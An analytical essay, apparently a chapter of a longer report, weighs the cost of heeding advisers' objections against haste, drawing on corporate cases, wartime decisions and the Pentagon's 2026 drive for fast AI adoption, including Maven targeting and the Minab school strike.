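Waymo and Cruise, two well-funded driverless-car companies, competed in San Francisco. In 2009 Google began the project that became Waymo. Cruise started in 2013, and General Motors bought it in 2016. Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, but in 2022 Cruise became the first to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. In August 2023 California allowed both companies to charge for rides in San Francisco around the clock.

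Cruise was expanding faster than Waymo. In 2023 it was operating or testing in cities from Phoenix to Miami, while Waymo concentrated on Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. That November, The New York Times reported that insiders blamed Cruise's troubles on a culture that put speed ahead of safety, and that its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wanted to dominate Waymo as Uber had dominated Lyft.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the company's cars weren't safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety.

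Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met regulators on October 3. Cruise's staff tried to play a video of the crash for the regulators but had connection problems, and they didn't mention the dragging aloud. An adviser who objected to that silence would have delayed Cruise by only the few seconds it takes to say that the car had dragged the woman.

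Vogt resigned in November 2023, and Cruise cut about a quarter of its staff the next month. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. Waymo kept expanding. In February 2026 it raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion and said it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas.

Waymo evidently didn't lose the race by expanding more slowly, but we can't conclude that it won because of its caution. It had started four years earlier than Cruise, so its technology may have been better. Its parent company, Alphabet, was also willing to cover many years of losses. Argo AI, a rival backed by Ford and Volkswagen, had no comparable crash but closed in 2022 because its backers stopped funding it. General Motors might have lost patience with Cruise even without the crash. When it withdrew,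 it cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition.

Luck also mattered, since the human driver might not have hit the pedestrian. Waymo's cars have had safety problems too. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because some had illegally passed stopped school buses. If one of those cars had killed a child, people might now describe Waymo as the reckless company.

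### The server nobody checked

Knight Capital, a large American stock trading firm, lost its independence after a mistake that a second person could have caught. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's order of October 2013, Knight had stopped using a piece of code in 2003 but never removed it. On July 27, 2012, Knight began installing new software on its servers in stages to prepare for a new New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, which was due to start on August 1. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work. Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

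| Time on August 1, 2012 | What happened |
|---|---|
| From about 8:01 a.m. | Knight's system sent staff the first of 97 emails that mentioned an error |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opened, and the old code on the eighth server began sending orders without stopping |
| The next 45 minutes | Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders |

Knight's staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The firm had soon bought about $3.5 billion of stock it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of stock it didn't have. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. Within a week, a group of investors rescued it with $400 million in exchange for most of the company. That December it agreed to merge with Getco, another trading firm, and the SEC later fined it $12 million.

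Suppose a second technician could have compared the eight servers in an hour for $200. The check would have been worth making if it had removed even a one-in-two-million chance of such a loss. Knight's trades happened too fast for anyone to advise on them, but the firm had several days to check the software. It could even have joined the program a day late and lost only that day's profit from it.

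As far as the order shows, nobody at Knight overruled an objection. The 97 emails came closest to being an objection, but Knight hadn't designed them as warnings, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The technician's mistake might have done little harm at a firm that traded more slowly or set a limit on its losses.

### Companies that heeded bad objections

Caution has also lost companies large markets, sometimes because the objection was wrong. In the 1930s Clarence Hickman, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone monopoly AT&T, built a working answering machine that recorded on magnetic tape. The historian Mark Clark found in company records that AT&T's managers held the technology back because they feared people would stop using the telephone for private or delicate business if someone might be recording them (*Suppressing Innovation*, 1993).

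Bell had the engineers and the money to continue, but German firms took the lead in tape recording. After the Second World War, the American company Ampex built a successful business on German designs. People went on telephoning after answering machines became common. By heeding the objection, AT&T missed out on a new industry, but it kept its telephone monopoly, and so its power to decide, for decades.

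An objection can also correctly identify a danger and still be a bad reason to wait. Sony, which had invented the Walkman, was selling portable digital players by 1999. But it also owned a major record label, and its early players didn't play MP3s directly, though most people shared music in that format. Apple introduced the iPod in 2001 and soon took over the market. In January 2005 Ken Kutaragi, the head of Sony's games business, said publicly that he and other employees had been frustrated for years by management's reluctance to make products like the iPod. According to the Associated Press, he mainly blamed the music and film units' worries about their rights.

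Those units were right that copying would hurt them, since record sales fell for years. But Sony's refusal did little to prevent the copying, because people could buy another company's player. The rule for deciding whether an objection is worth a delay considers the chance of harm, which was high here, and the share of it that waiting could prevent, which was close to zero. The objectors also had their own sales to protect. An AI adviser has no sales of its own to protect, but a division that writes its instructions or chooses the documents it reads could give it the same bias.

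Intel underestimated what it would give up by refusing to supply the iPhone's chip. Apple had offered it a fixed price for the chip before the phone came out in 2007. Paul Otellini, then Intel's chief executive, told The Atlantic in 2013 that he turned the deal down because the price was below Intel's forecast of its costs, although his gut had told him to accept. The forecast turned out to be wrong, and sales were 100 times what anyone had expected.

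His account is weaker evidence than AT&T's records, because he gave it years later, when everyone knew how well the iPhone had sold. Intel's technology may also have been a poor fit. According to Walter Isaacson's biography of Steve Jobs, an Apple executive later argued against using Intel's chips in the iPad because they used too much power.

All three companies were rich enough to survive the loss, as Google was after holding back its chatbots, but smaller companies may not be. Gavilan Computer had $31 million from investors and an early technical lead, but it filed for bankruptcy in October 1984 after delays that let competitors into its market. Eisenhardt blames indecision as well as delay, and doesn't describe Gavilan heeding any objection.

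### Judging a company by how things turned out

We can't use these cases to estimate how often caution or haste ruins a company, because writers choose the dramatic ones. They rarely write about the hundreds of trading firms that skipped a check in 2012 and lost nothing, or about a company that acted on an objection and lost three weeks.

Studying only successful companies leads to a different mistake. Suppose 100 hasty start-ups and 100 careful ones are each worth $10 million. Ten of the hasty ones grow tenfold in value and the other 90 fail. Of the careful ones, 60 double and 40 fail. Counting failures as zero, the average careful company is now worth $12 million, while the average hasty one is still worth $10 million. But anyone who studies the ten largest companies will find only hasty ones, and may conclude that haste causes success.

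A founder choosing how to run a company should therefore look at all 200. Someone worried about who will gain control has more reason to look at the top ten, which now hold about 45% of the industry's value. Hasty people could end up running the largest companies even if haste is a poor bet for each company.

People also rate advice by its results. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people rated the same decision, such as a surgeon's choice to operate, more highly when the patient did well, even though the information behind it was the same. Barry Staw found a similar effect in *Attribution of the "Causes" of Performance* (1975). He had small groups analyze a company's finances, then told them at random that they had done well or badly. Groups told they had done well remembered better communication and more openness to change.

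This is a problem for Eisenhardt's study, because the executives in it already knew how their companies were doing when they described how their teams worked. An executive at a failing company may remember an ordinary discussion as indecision. Dates are harder to distort than impressions, so her measurements of how long decisions took are probably more reliable than the descriptions of how people made them.

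To judge an objection fairly, we have to consider what people knew at the time. In October 1998, the American record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, to stop its sale. An appeals court ruled for the manufacturer the following June. If the court had ruled the other way, Apple might never have made the iPod, and Sony might have looked wise to listen to its music executives.

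## Whether better-advised states win wars and crises

A state fights few wars, and losing one can end its independence, whereas a company that misjudges a product launch can usually try again next year. A national leader therefore has more to lose than an executive, both by waiting too long and by ignoring a correct warning. Historians can often check what the leader knew, because governments keep minutes and eventually open their archives. The advisers in those archives are generals, diplomats and intelligence officers, not AI systems.

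### Who gets to warn the leader

In *Bureaucracies at War* (2024), Tyler Jost tries to explain why some governments blunder into conflicts more often than others. He classifies governments by how information reaches the leader. In an *integrated* system, the diplomatic, defense and intelligence services have regular access to the leader and can read and dispute one another's reports. In a *siloed* system, each service reports to her separately, so nobody checks what the others tell her. In a *fragmented* system, she decides without them, and officials have little reason to collect information that she won't use.

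Jost's data cover 152 countries from 1946 to 2015. He counts an international crisis as a failure if the state that started it didn't achieve its main aims. By this measure, more than half of the crises that states have started since the Second World War failed. In the book's opening pages, *Why Study National Security Institutions?*, he reports that states with integrated systems were "significantly less likely" to start crises that failed. This means the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't show how large the difference is. Mastro's (2025) review of the book, *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, highlights Jost's finding that the design of these systems predicted success better than whether the state was a democracy.

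Jost's measure counts only the crises a state starts, so it can't show what the state loses by being cautious. Suppose a government considers ten confrontations, starts the two it is surest of and wins both. It gets a perfect score, even if it would also have won three of the eight it declined. The measure also doesn't count the loss of a province that a neighbor seizes while the government is debating.

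A bad decision can turn out well, so Jost looks for patterns across many crises, as he explains in *CCP Wartime Decisionmaking*, a ChinaTalk interview about his book. He uses individual cases to show how advice did or did not get through.

His comparison of two decisions by Mao Zedong is useful because the leader is the same in both. In the spring of 1962, Mao learned that Chiang Kai-shek, who ruled Taiwan, was preparing to invade the mainland. China's diplomats suspected that Chiang was acting without American support. Mao moved troops openly while the diplomats had their ambassador in Warsaw ask the Americans whether they supported Chiang's plan. The Americans replied that they did not, in an answer President Kennedy personally approved, and Mao did not attack.

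By 1969, Mao had purged many of the officials who might have advised him. He ordered an ambush of Soviet troops on the border, expecting the Soviet Union to back down. It escalated instead, and by the fall it was making veiled nuclear threats. Jost says Soviet records from before the ambush show no sign of a planned attack on China.

In 1962, Mao could wait for an answer because his troops were already moving. In several of Jost's other cases, the leader could have heard the objections in a meeting or two, because they already existed. Before India set up outposts in 1961 on land that China also claimed, its defense advisers feared that it couldn't hold them. Before the United States escalated the war in Vietnam in 1965, American war games had forecast that bombing would fail to end North Vietnam's support for the insurgency. Before Pakistan seized the Kargil heights in 1999, its diplomats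 knew that other countries wouldn't tolerate the seizure.

Mastro doubts that someone in the bureaucracy always had the right answer. Officials also lack information, and they interpret what they have differently. Leaders can dismiss an accurate report because it doesn't fit their beliefs. She adds that it is unclear which kinds of bureaucracy can put information together fastest in a crisis, or how much information is enough. Jost's result therefore supports listening to advisers who can challenge one another, but it doesn't establish how long a leader should listen.

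### Do democracies choose their wars better?

A free press and an elected opposition can also warn a leader. In *Democracy, War Initiation, and Victory*, Reiter and Stam (1998) tested two explanations of why democracies might win wars. Democracies should do well in every war if they fight better, and especially well in the wars they start if they choose their wars better. Reiter and Stam's later book, *Democracies at War*, gives these results for wars since 1816, leaving out draws.

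| Government | Won when it started the war | Won when another state attacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 14 of 15 (93%) | 12 of 19 (63%) |
| Mixed | 21 of 36 (58%) | 18 of 45 (40%) |
| Dictatorship | 21 of 35 (60%) | 16 of 47 (34%) |

Reiter and Stam think elected leaders choose carefully partly because they expect voters to punish them for a defeat. Open debate also helps, since critics can expose a bad plan before the army carries it out, while a dictator may hear only from people who are afraid of him.

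The table supports this explanation less than it seems to. Democracies won 33 percentage points more often than dictatorships in wars they started, but also 29 points more often in wars that others started, which careful choice can't explain. Reed and Clark (2000), in *War Initiators and War Winners*, consider whether choosing wars well and fighting well both matter.

The political scientist Michael Desch doubts that democracy does much to help states win wars. He argues that many of the wars used as evidence are poor tests because one side was far stronger, or because a democracy won alongside a dictatorship, as the United States and Britain did with the Soviet Union in the Second World War. Rich, powerful states tend to win, and many democracies have been rich and powerful.

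Alexander Downes's *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?* (2009) finds that democracies are no longer significantly more likely to win once draws are restored to the data and states that joined a war later are separated from those in it at the start. The most important cell has only 15 wars, so such choices can change the answer. If democracies really won 60% of the wars they started, they would win at least 14 of 15 about once in 200 tries. If three of those 14 victories were really draws, the record would be 11 of 15, and at the same 60% rate a result at least that good would occur by luck more than a fifth of the time.

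Downes also uses Vietnam as a counterexample, and here he disagrees with Jost. Jost argues that President Johnson escalated the war partly because he had cut himself off from good information. Downes argues that Johnson knew his prospects were poor and escalated anyway because he feared the political consequences at home of losing Vietnam. If Downes is right, better advice about the war would have made little difference, because someone would have had to change Johnson's mind about what a retreat would do to his presidency.

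### Japan, 1941: a correct forecast and a shrinking stock of oil

In the summer of 1941, about 35 young officials, officers and businessmen at Japan's new Total War Research Institute acted as the cabinet in a simulated war against the United States. They concluded that Japan would win early battles, run short of ships and supplies, and eventually lose, and that the Soviet Union would join the war against it near the end. In late August they presented this to the real cabinet. According to Naoki Inose's 1983 history of the exercise, the war minister, Hideki Tojo, replied that war doesn't go according to plan, and that nobody had expected Japan to beat Russia in 1904 and 1905 either.

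By then, each week of waiting weakened Japan's position. The United States had supplied about 80% of Japan's oil and had just cut it off. Japan had roughly 43 million barrels in stock, and in October its naval chief of staff, Osami Nagano, complained that the navy was burning 400 tons an hour. At that rate, the navy alone used about 5% of the stock a month. American shipyards were also building a fleet that Japan couldn't match.

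But the oil shortage was a reason to hurry only if Japan meant to fight. The Americans wanted Japan to leave China, and a government that believed the institute's forecast could have offered to leave in return for oil. Japan's leaders thought retreat would end the country's standing as a great power, and historians still argue about whether Washington would have accepted a compromise.

Japan's leaders did take time to consult. After Tojo became prime minister in October, he reopened the question of war at the emperor's wish, and the government made its final decision on December 1, three months after hearing the forecast. The delay used up some 15% of their oil, and they still did not heed the objection. The war killed about three million Japanese and ended in occupation, the loss of the empire and Tojo's execution.

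### July 1914: when every day seemed to count

The armies of 1914 depended on reservists and railways. A country that called up its reservists late might face an enemy already at the border. On July 31, General Joseph Joffre told the French government that each day's delay would mean giving up 15 to 20 kilometers of territory. German planners counted on beating France in about six weeks, before Russia's huge army was ready, so they thought they couldn't let Russia mobilize first.

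The German government had good advice in 1914. Its ambassador in London, Karl von Lichnowsky, warned repeatedly that Britain would probably fight. On August 1, when a misunderstanding briefly suggested that Britain and France might stay out, Kaiser Wilhelm II wanted to send the whole army against Russia. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, said the army could not improvise the movement of a million men. The staff had stopped updating its plan for a war in the east alone in 1913. An adviser who objected to that decision at the time would not have delayed mobilization in 1914.

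Austria-Hungary, by contrast, had waited almost four weeks after the assassination of its crown prince on June 28 to send Serbia an ultimatum. The Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, resisted an attack for the first two weeks because he feared a general war. Many soldiers were also on leave for the harvest. Germany had urged its ally to strike while Europe was still shocked by the murder. A quick strike might have kept the war local, or Russia might have come to Serbia's aid as it did in July.

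Scholars disagree about how much the mobilization timetables mattered in 1914. Stephen Van Evera argued in *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* (1984) that leaders greatly exaggerated the advantage of attacking first, which would mean that they had more time to listen to advice than they believed. Marc Trachtenberg replied in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990) that governments understood that mobilizing meant war and chose it knowingly. If so, lack of time did not start the war.

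Speed didn't bring Germany the quick victory it had planned. Its army overran far more of France than Joffre had feared a day's delay would lose, but the French and British stopped it at the Marne in September. Four years later the German, Austro-Hungarian and Russian monarchies had all fallen.

### Cuba, 1962: time to change one's mind

On October 16, 1962, Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He and most of his advisers at first favored an air strike. But intelligence analysts thought the missiles weren't ready to fire, and the Soviet government didn't know he had found out. He therefore had time to let his advisers argue in secret for most of a week. By the time he spoke to the public on October 22, he had chosen a naval blockade, which he could follow with an air strike if it failed. He later said that he would probably have chosen less prudently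 if he had been forced to decide in the first 24 hours.

An air strike became more dangerous while the advisers talked. By October 19, the analysts thought some of the missiles could be launched within hours of an order, and work continued on the others. But Kennedy also learned more about what a strike could achieve. On October 21, the air force general who would have led it told him that he couldn't promise to destroy every missile.

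Kennedy and his advisers did not know the most important argument against invading Cuba, which was that more than 40,000 Soviet troops were there, several times the American estimate, with dozens of short-range nuclear weapons. The extra days of discussion still helped Kennedy avoid that danger.

The advisers weren't always the cautious ones, either. On October 27, most of them opposed trading American missiles in Turkey for the Soviet missiles in Cuba. The historian Sheldon Stern, who studied the recordings of the meetings, shows that Kennedy argued for the trade against nearly everyone. Kennedy secretly agreed to it, and the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles. The week of debate improved his first decision, but deferring to the majority might have made his last one worse.

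Luck mattered too. That same day, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. If the captain had fired it, people might now remember the blockade as a disastrous half-measure.

### France, 1936: a government that waited

France is the clearest candidate for a state that lost by deliberating. On March 7, 1936, Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, the part of Germany next to France, which two treaties barred his army from entering. The French government asked its generals whether they could drive the Germans out. General Maurice Gamelin said he had no force ready to go in quickly and France would need to mobilize. French intelligence estimated German strength there at 295,000 men, but it counted police and Nazi paramilitaries as soldiers. France consulted Britain and appealed to the League of Nations,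 but did not attack.

Germany kept the Rhineland, later fortified its border, and conquered France in six weeks in 1940. Winston Churchill argued in *The Gathering Storm* (1948) that French mobilization in 1936 would have forced Hitler to retreat and might have brought him down. Stephen Schuker's *France and the Remilitarization of the Rhineland, 1936* (1986) argues that France had no realistic chance to act, because it lacked money, public support and an ally willing to fight. Other research has found that the German troops had orders to resist as they fell back, so a French advance might have started a war.

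If Churchill was right, heeding the generals' objection was one of the worst mistakes of the century. But the mistake was partly due to inaccurate advice. Ministers who believed they faced 295,000 soldiers had good reason to hesitate, and an honest count would have taken no longer. If Schuker is right, the delay hardly mattered, because France wouldn't have marched however quickly its generals had answered. Either way, four years of other decisions about tanks, alliances and strategy came between the Rhineland crisis and the defeat.

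### Too few wars to select the careful

Competition would weed out cautious states only if wars eliminated many states and caution affected which ones. In *State Death* (2007), Tanisha Fazal counts 207 states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2000. Of these, 66 ceased to exist, 50 of them by violence, but very few died violently after 1945. She found that states between two rivals were especially likely to die, which suggests that location mattered a great deal. Better advisers could not have changed Poland's location between Germany and the Soviet Union in 1939.

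Japan, Germany and France all suffered crushing defeats and still exist, whereas a failed company's assets go to whoever bids for them. But their governments fell after those defeats, so the leaders in charge lost the power to decide.

Even if states died much more often, selection would be slow. Suppose there are 100 hasty states and 100 careful ones, and each fights a war for its survival every 50 years. The hasty states have a 10% chance of dying in each war, and the careful ones 5%. After 200 years, about 66 hasty states and 81 careful ones remain, so the careful states' share has risen only from 50% to 55%. If haste were safer instead, the careful states' share would fall just as slowly.

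States also don't keep the same advisory system for 200 years. Jost finds that nearly two in five leaders since 1946 changed their system from one of his types to another, and that more than a third of those leaders did so more than once. Winter's objection to Alchian therefore applies even more strongly to states than to companies. Mao's China had an integrated system in 1962 and a fragmented one in 1969, so its survival isn't evidence for either.

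Nuclear weapons further weaken selection for better-advised states, which depends on those states outliving their rivals. A war between two nuclear states could destroy the careful one along with the hasty one.

Pressure and imitation are more plausible. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1871, other countries copied its general staff, a permanent body of officers who plan wars. Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, which brought ministers and military chiefs together, became a model for the American National Security Council and for India's first defence arrangements after independence. Rivalry spread these advisory bodies, although a general staff can plan so rigidly that nobody can change course, as Moltke's did.

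Governments can't copy what works unless they can identify it. If good advice raised the chance of success in a crisis from 45% to 55%, a researcher would need about 390 crises with good advice and 390 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A state that started one crisis every ten years would take 3,900 years to start 390, so its leaders will probably learn from a few famous victories instead, as Tojo did from Japan's war with Russia.

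Leaders lose office much more often than states disappear, so any selection probably works faster on leaders, but it may not favor those who get good advice. Jost argues that officials informed enough to prevent a blunder are also well placed to oppose a leader in public, or even to overthrow her. Leaders who fear this shut these officials out and accept worse information. Mao's miscalculation in 1969 led to veiled nuclear threats against China, but he stayed in power until his death in 1976.

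## Armed forces that put speed of AI adoption first

In January 2026, the United States made fast adoption of AI official policy for its armed forces. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the policy in a memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins." He added that his commanders had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

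In AI research, *alignment* usually means how well a system's behavior matches what people intend. Hegseth didn't define the term, so his sentence could cover both a chatbot that pads a report and a targeting program that picks the wrong building. Earlier we compared the loss from a delay with the likely loss from a flaw for each plan separately, but Hegseth ranked the two risks for every system at once. Even if he is right about most systems, an officer who hears a specific objection to one of them still has to work out whether that system is an exception.

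### What Hegseth ordered

| Deadline | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Within 7 days | An office that refuses the Pentagon's AI office data must justify the refusal to an under secretary |
| Within 30 days | Each service, command and agency picks at least three AI projects to speed up |
| Within 30 days of a model's public release | The armed forces can use it |
| Within 180 days | New AI contracts allow "any lawful use," the condition Anthropic refused |
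| Within six months | Seven "pace-setting projects" give their first demonstrations |

Hegseth told the Pentagon's AI office to measure how fast it deploys the pace-setting projects, how long operations take, how much people use AI systems, and what effect the systems have on missions. Usage and effect would decide most future funding. Air University, an Air Force institution, reports that he wanted the speed measures within 30 days, but he set no date for the measures of effect. He also didn't ask the office to measure how often the systems are wrong.

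Hegseth listed testing, certification and security approvals among the areas where the Pentagon had to remove "blockers," and ordered a Barrier Removal Board to meet monthly, with the power to waive any requirement not set by law. The board therefore can't waive the realistic operational tests that a major weapon program must by law complete before full production. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* sets Hegseth's demands for speed beside other binding requirements in the defense act for 2026. But the board could presumably waive the rule that senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use, because that rule comes from the department's own 2023 directive.

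In July 2026 the Navy adopted a strategy that repeats Hegseth's trade-off almost word for word, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy CTO*. The strategy's main measure of success is the average time from collecting data to using it in battle. The U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026) adds that the Navy will push decisions about risk "to the lowest level," which may let an officer accept a risk that a committee would once have debated.

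The Navy also planned an AI War Council, due by the end of December. DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026) reports that the council will approve in advance the wartime changes to rules on data sharing, secrecy and AI deployment. The council will therefore have time to take advice on them, as a trading firm does when it sets limits for its software.

In September, Hegseth also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone programs together. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials want it to start operating by October 1, 2027. If Congress doesn't pass the legislation they want, the secretary can delegate powers he already has.

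### Why a slow force might lose

A force that adopts a system late also learns late how it fails, and its opponent may be learning in the meantime. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Congress that American Excalibur guided shells hit their targets about 70% of the time when Ukraine first used them, but only about 6% of the time six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming. If an army had needed six months to approve a fix, its shells would usually have missed for most of that time.

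Suppose a force updates its software every two weeks and each update makes it 5% more effective. After a year it is about 3.6 times as effective as it was at the start, while a force that updates every two months is only 1.3 times as effective as it was. If the faster force stops once for six weeks to heed an objection, it loses three updates and ends the year about 14% less effective than it would have been. If it instead adds a two-day review to every update, it loses about as much. So a force that wants to learn quickly has as much reason to shorten its routine reviews as to avoid a single long stop.

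The United States may also be slow for reasons unrelated to safety. FPRI (2026), a foreign policy think tank, argues that bureaucracy keeps existing technology from spreading through the American military, while China is good at adopting technology on a large scale. Some of the reported time savings from AI are large. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, says AI can draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200, according to Fortune (2026). The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* mentions a submarine planning task that went from 160 hours to ten minutes.

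Fast decisions can also matter in themselves. If an enemy missile launcher moves every 20 minutes, a force that takes 30 minutes to find it and decide to fire will keep hitting empty ground, while a force that takes 10 minutes has a chance of hitting it.

### Fast adoption of what?

Critics reply that a force can adopt AI quickly without fighting any better. More people using a chatbot, or finishing reports sooner with it, doesn't show that the reports are right.

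The same goes for updates. Suppose half of the fast force's updates make it 5% more effective and the other half make it 5% less effective. After a year of updating every two weeks, it is about 3% less effective than when it started. If a two-day review before each update raises the share of good updates to three quarters, the force makes fewer updates but ends the year about 70% more effective than when it started.

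The Pentagon's main targeting software, Palantir's Maven Smart System, shows why speed alone is a poor measure. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that Maven combines radar, satellite, drone and other data into one picture of the battlefield and can propose which unit should strike a target and how. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, puts Maven's reported accuracy at roughly 60%. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers correctly identified objects such as tanks about 84% of the time, and that one operator could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven, up from 30 without it.

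If nobody corrected Maven's mistakes, an hour's work would go from about 25 correct targets and 5 wrong ones to 48 correct and 32 wrong. The number of correct targets would nearly double, but there would be more than six times as many errors. In practice, people check its suggestions, and newer versions may be more accurate. But an office that measured only speed would record the rise from 30 to 80 targets an hour and not the increase in errors.

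Federal auditors found that the Pentagon was not well prepared to catch such problems. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on six projects had identified risks in using their systems in the field, and officials on three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring their systems after deployment. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage.

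The division that promotes responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete. Hegseth's memorandum can't have caused all of this, because the division's working council had already stopped meeting between late 2024 and August 2025. But officials told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts.

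Another audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), found that the agencies it reviewed, including the Pentagon, did not regularly collect and share lessons from buying AI. A force that adopts AI early but doesn't record what went wrong loses much of the benefit of going first.

Testing may even save time, so a commander who treats every test as an obstacle may end up waiting longer. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* describes an audit that compared the Pentagon with companies known for bringing complex products to market quickly. Those companies involved testers early and tested repeatedly. The auditors thought the Pentagon could buy weapons faster if it did the same.

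By December 2026 there was more evidence of activity than of results. *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (Jamison, 2026) reported in June that the Pentagon had chosen 25 companies for an event in one of the pace-setting projects. The Pentagon later awarded an $821 million order for work on its data platform and renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. These steps do not show whether the armed forces have become better at fighting.

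### Buying, fighting and going to war

People who argue about military speed often mix up decisions about which systems to buy, what to strike in battle, and whether to fight at all. An adviser's objection disadvantages a force differently in each case.

| Decision | Time usually available | Cost of heeding an objection |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a system | Months or years | Usually weeks or months |
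| Choosing what to strike | Seconds to days | Minutes or hours for a building, perhaps the whole opportunity for a moving target |
| Going to war | Days to months | Often nothing for a state that can choose the date, possibly a great deal for one under attack |

In peacetime, a delay in buying a system does harm mainly if war starts before the system is ready. If the chance of war is 5% a year, the chance that one starts during a six-week delay is about 0.6%. But a force that waits six weeks for every upgrade will enter any war six weeks behind where it could have been, and a delay harms a force already at war immediately.

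A president can still take time to decide whether to start a war, even when a rival can choose targets in seconds. The main exception is a warning of a nuclear attack, when a leader may have only minutes. Another would be a system that retaliates on its own, because leaders would have to get advice before buying it.

### The school at Minab

On February 28, 2026, at the start of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, relaying a Bloomberg report on the Pentagon's internal investigation, reports that the strike killed 123 children. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming assault had left less time to finalize targets.

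The Minab school had once been part of a military compound. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, also citing Bloomberg, reports that satellite images showed changes to the site dating back nearly a decade. Maven had helped cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes, and some staff expected it to catch outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blame people rather than AI.

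Whoever was at fault, an analyst had already noted the changes in 2019, but in a program that wasn't connected to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Acting on the note would have removed one target out of more than 1,000, and the building would still have been there after a check. Even if every target had needed an hour's check, 100 analysts could have checked 1,000 targets in ten hours. With a longer delay, the attackers might have lost the advantage of surprise, but the choice of when and how heavily to attack had made hours scarce.

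Hegseth had also made a 90% cut to the teams that check targets for danger to civilians, according to Michigan Public (2026). Officials told Bloomberg that nobody from those teams had reviewed the school. Lawfare points out that the Pentagon had built up this work partly to make its forces more effective, since a missile that hits a school can't be used on a military target.

Palantir has since added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags reasons to drop it. A person familiar with the software told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies. The feature is an AI adviser in our sense, added to a system built for speed. Its checks should take far less time than a human review, but it helps only if officers heed its warnings.

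### Does China wait for its own reviews?

Hegseth's case is stronger if America's rivals skip the reviews he wants to cut. China does want military AI quickly. Its 2019 defense white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon, and in 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party congress that China would speed up development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces. Georgetown University researchers who studied thousands of the Chinese military's procurement requests found AI projects for combat vehicles, ship tracking, target acquisition and deepfakes, according to The Decoder.

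Chinese diplomats have been more cautious. In a 2021 position paper for a United Nations conference on conventional weapons, they urged major powers to develop military AI prudently and not to seek absolute military advantage. They also said people should keep control of weapons and be able to stop them at any time. They wrote the paper for foreign governments and it bound nobody, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese commanders do.

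China's rules on testing military equipment, in force since February 2022, require performance tests and then operational trials before the military approves equipment for general service, with further assessment afterwards, according to the official summary. Outsiders can't tell from the summary how long this takes or how often commanders cut it short for AI. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found defense experts worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and whether they could trust AI in command.

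China's written policy calls for reviews, and some Chinese experts see reasons for them. If Chinese commanders really wait for the trials, the United States loses less ground by pausing than Hegseth's talk of a race implies. If they don't wait, China may field systems sooner that work less well, and the United States would have to judge how much worse those systems are.

### War games with language models

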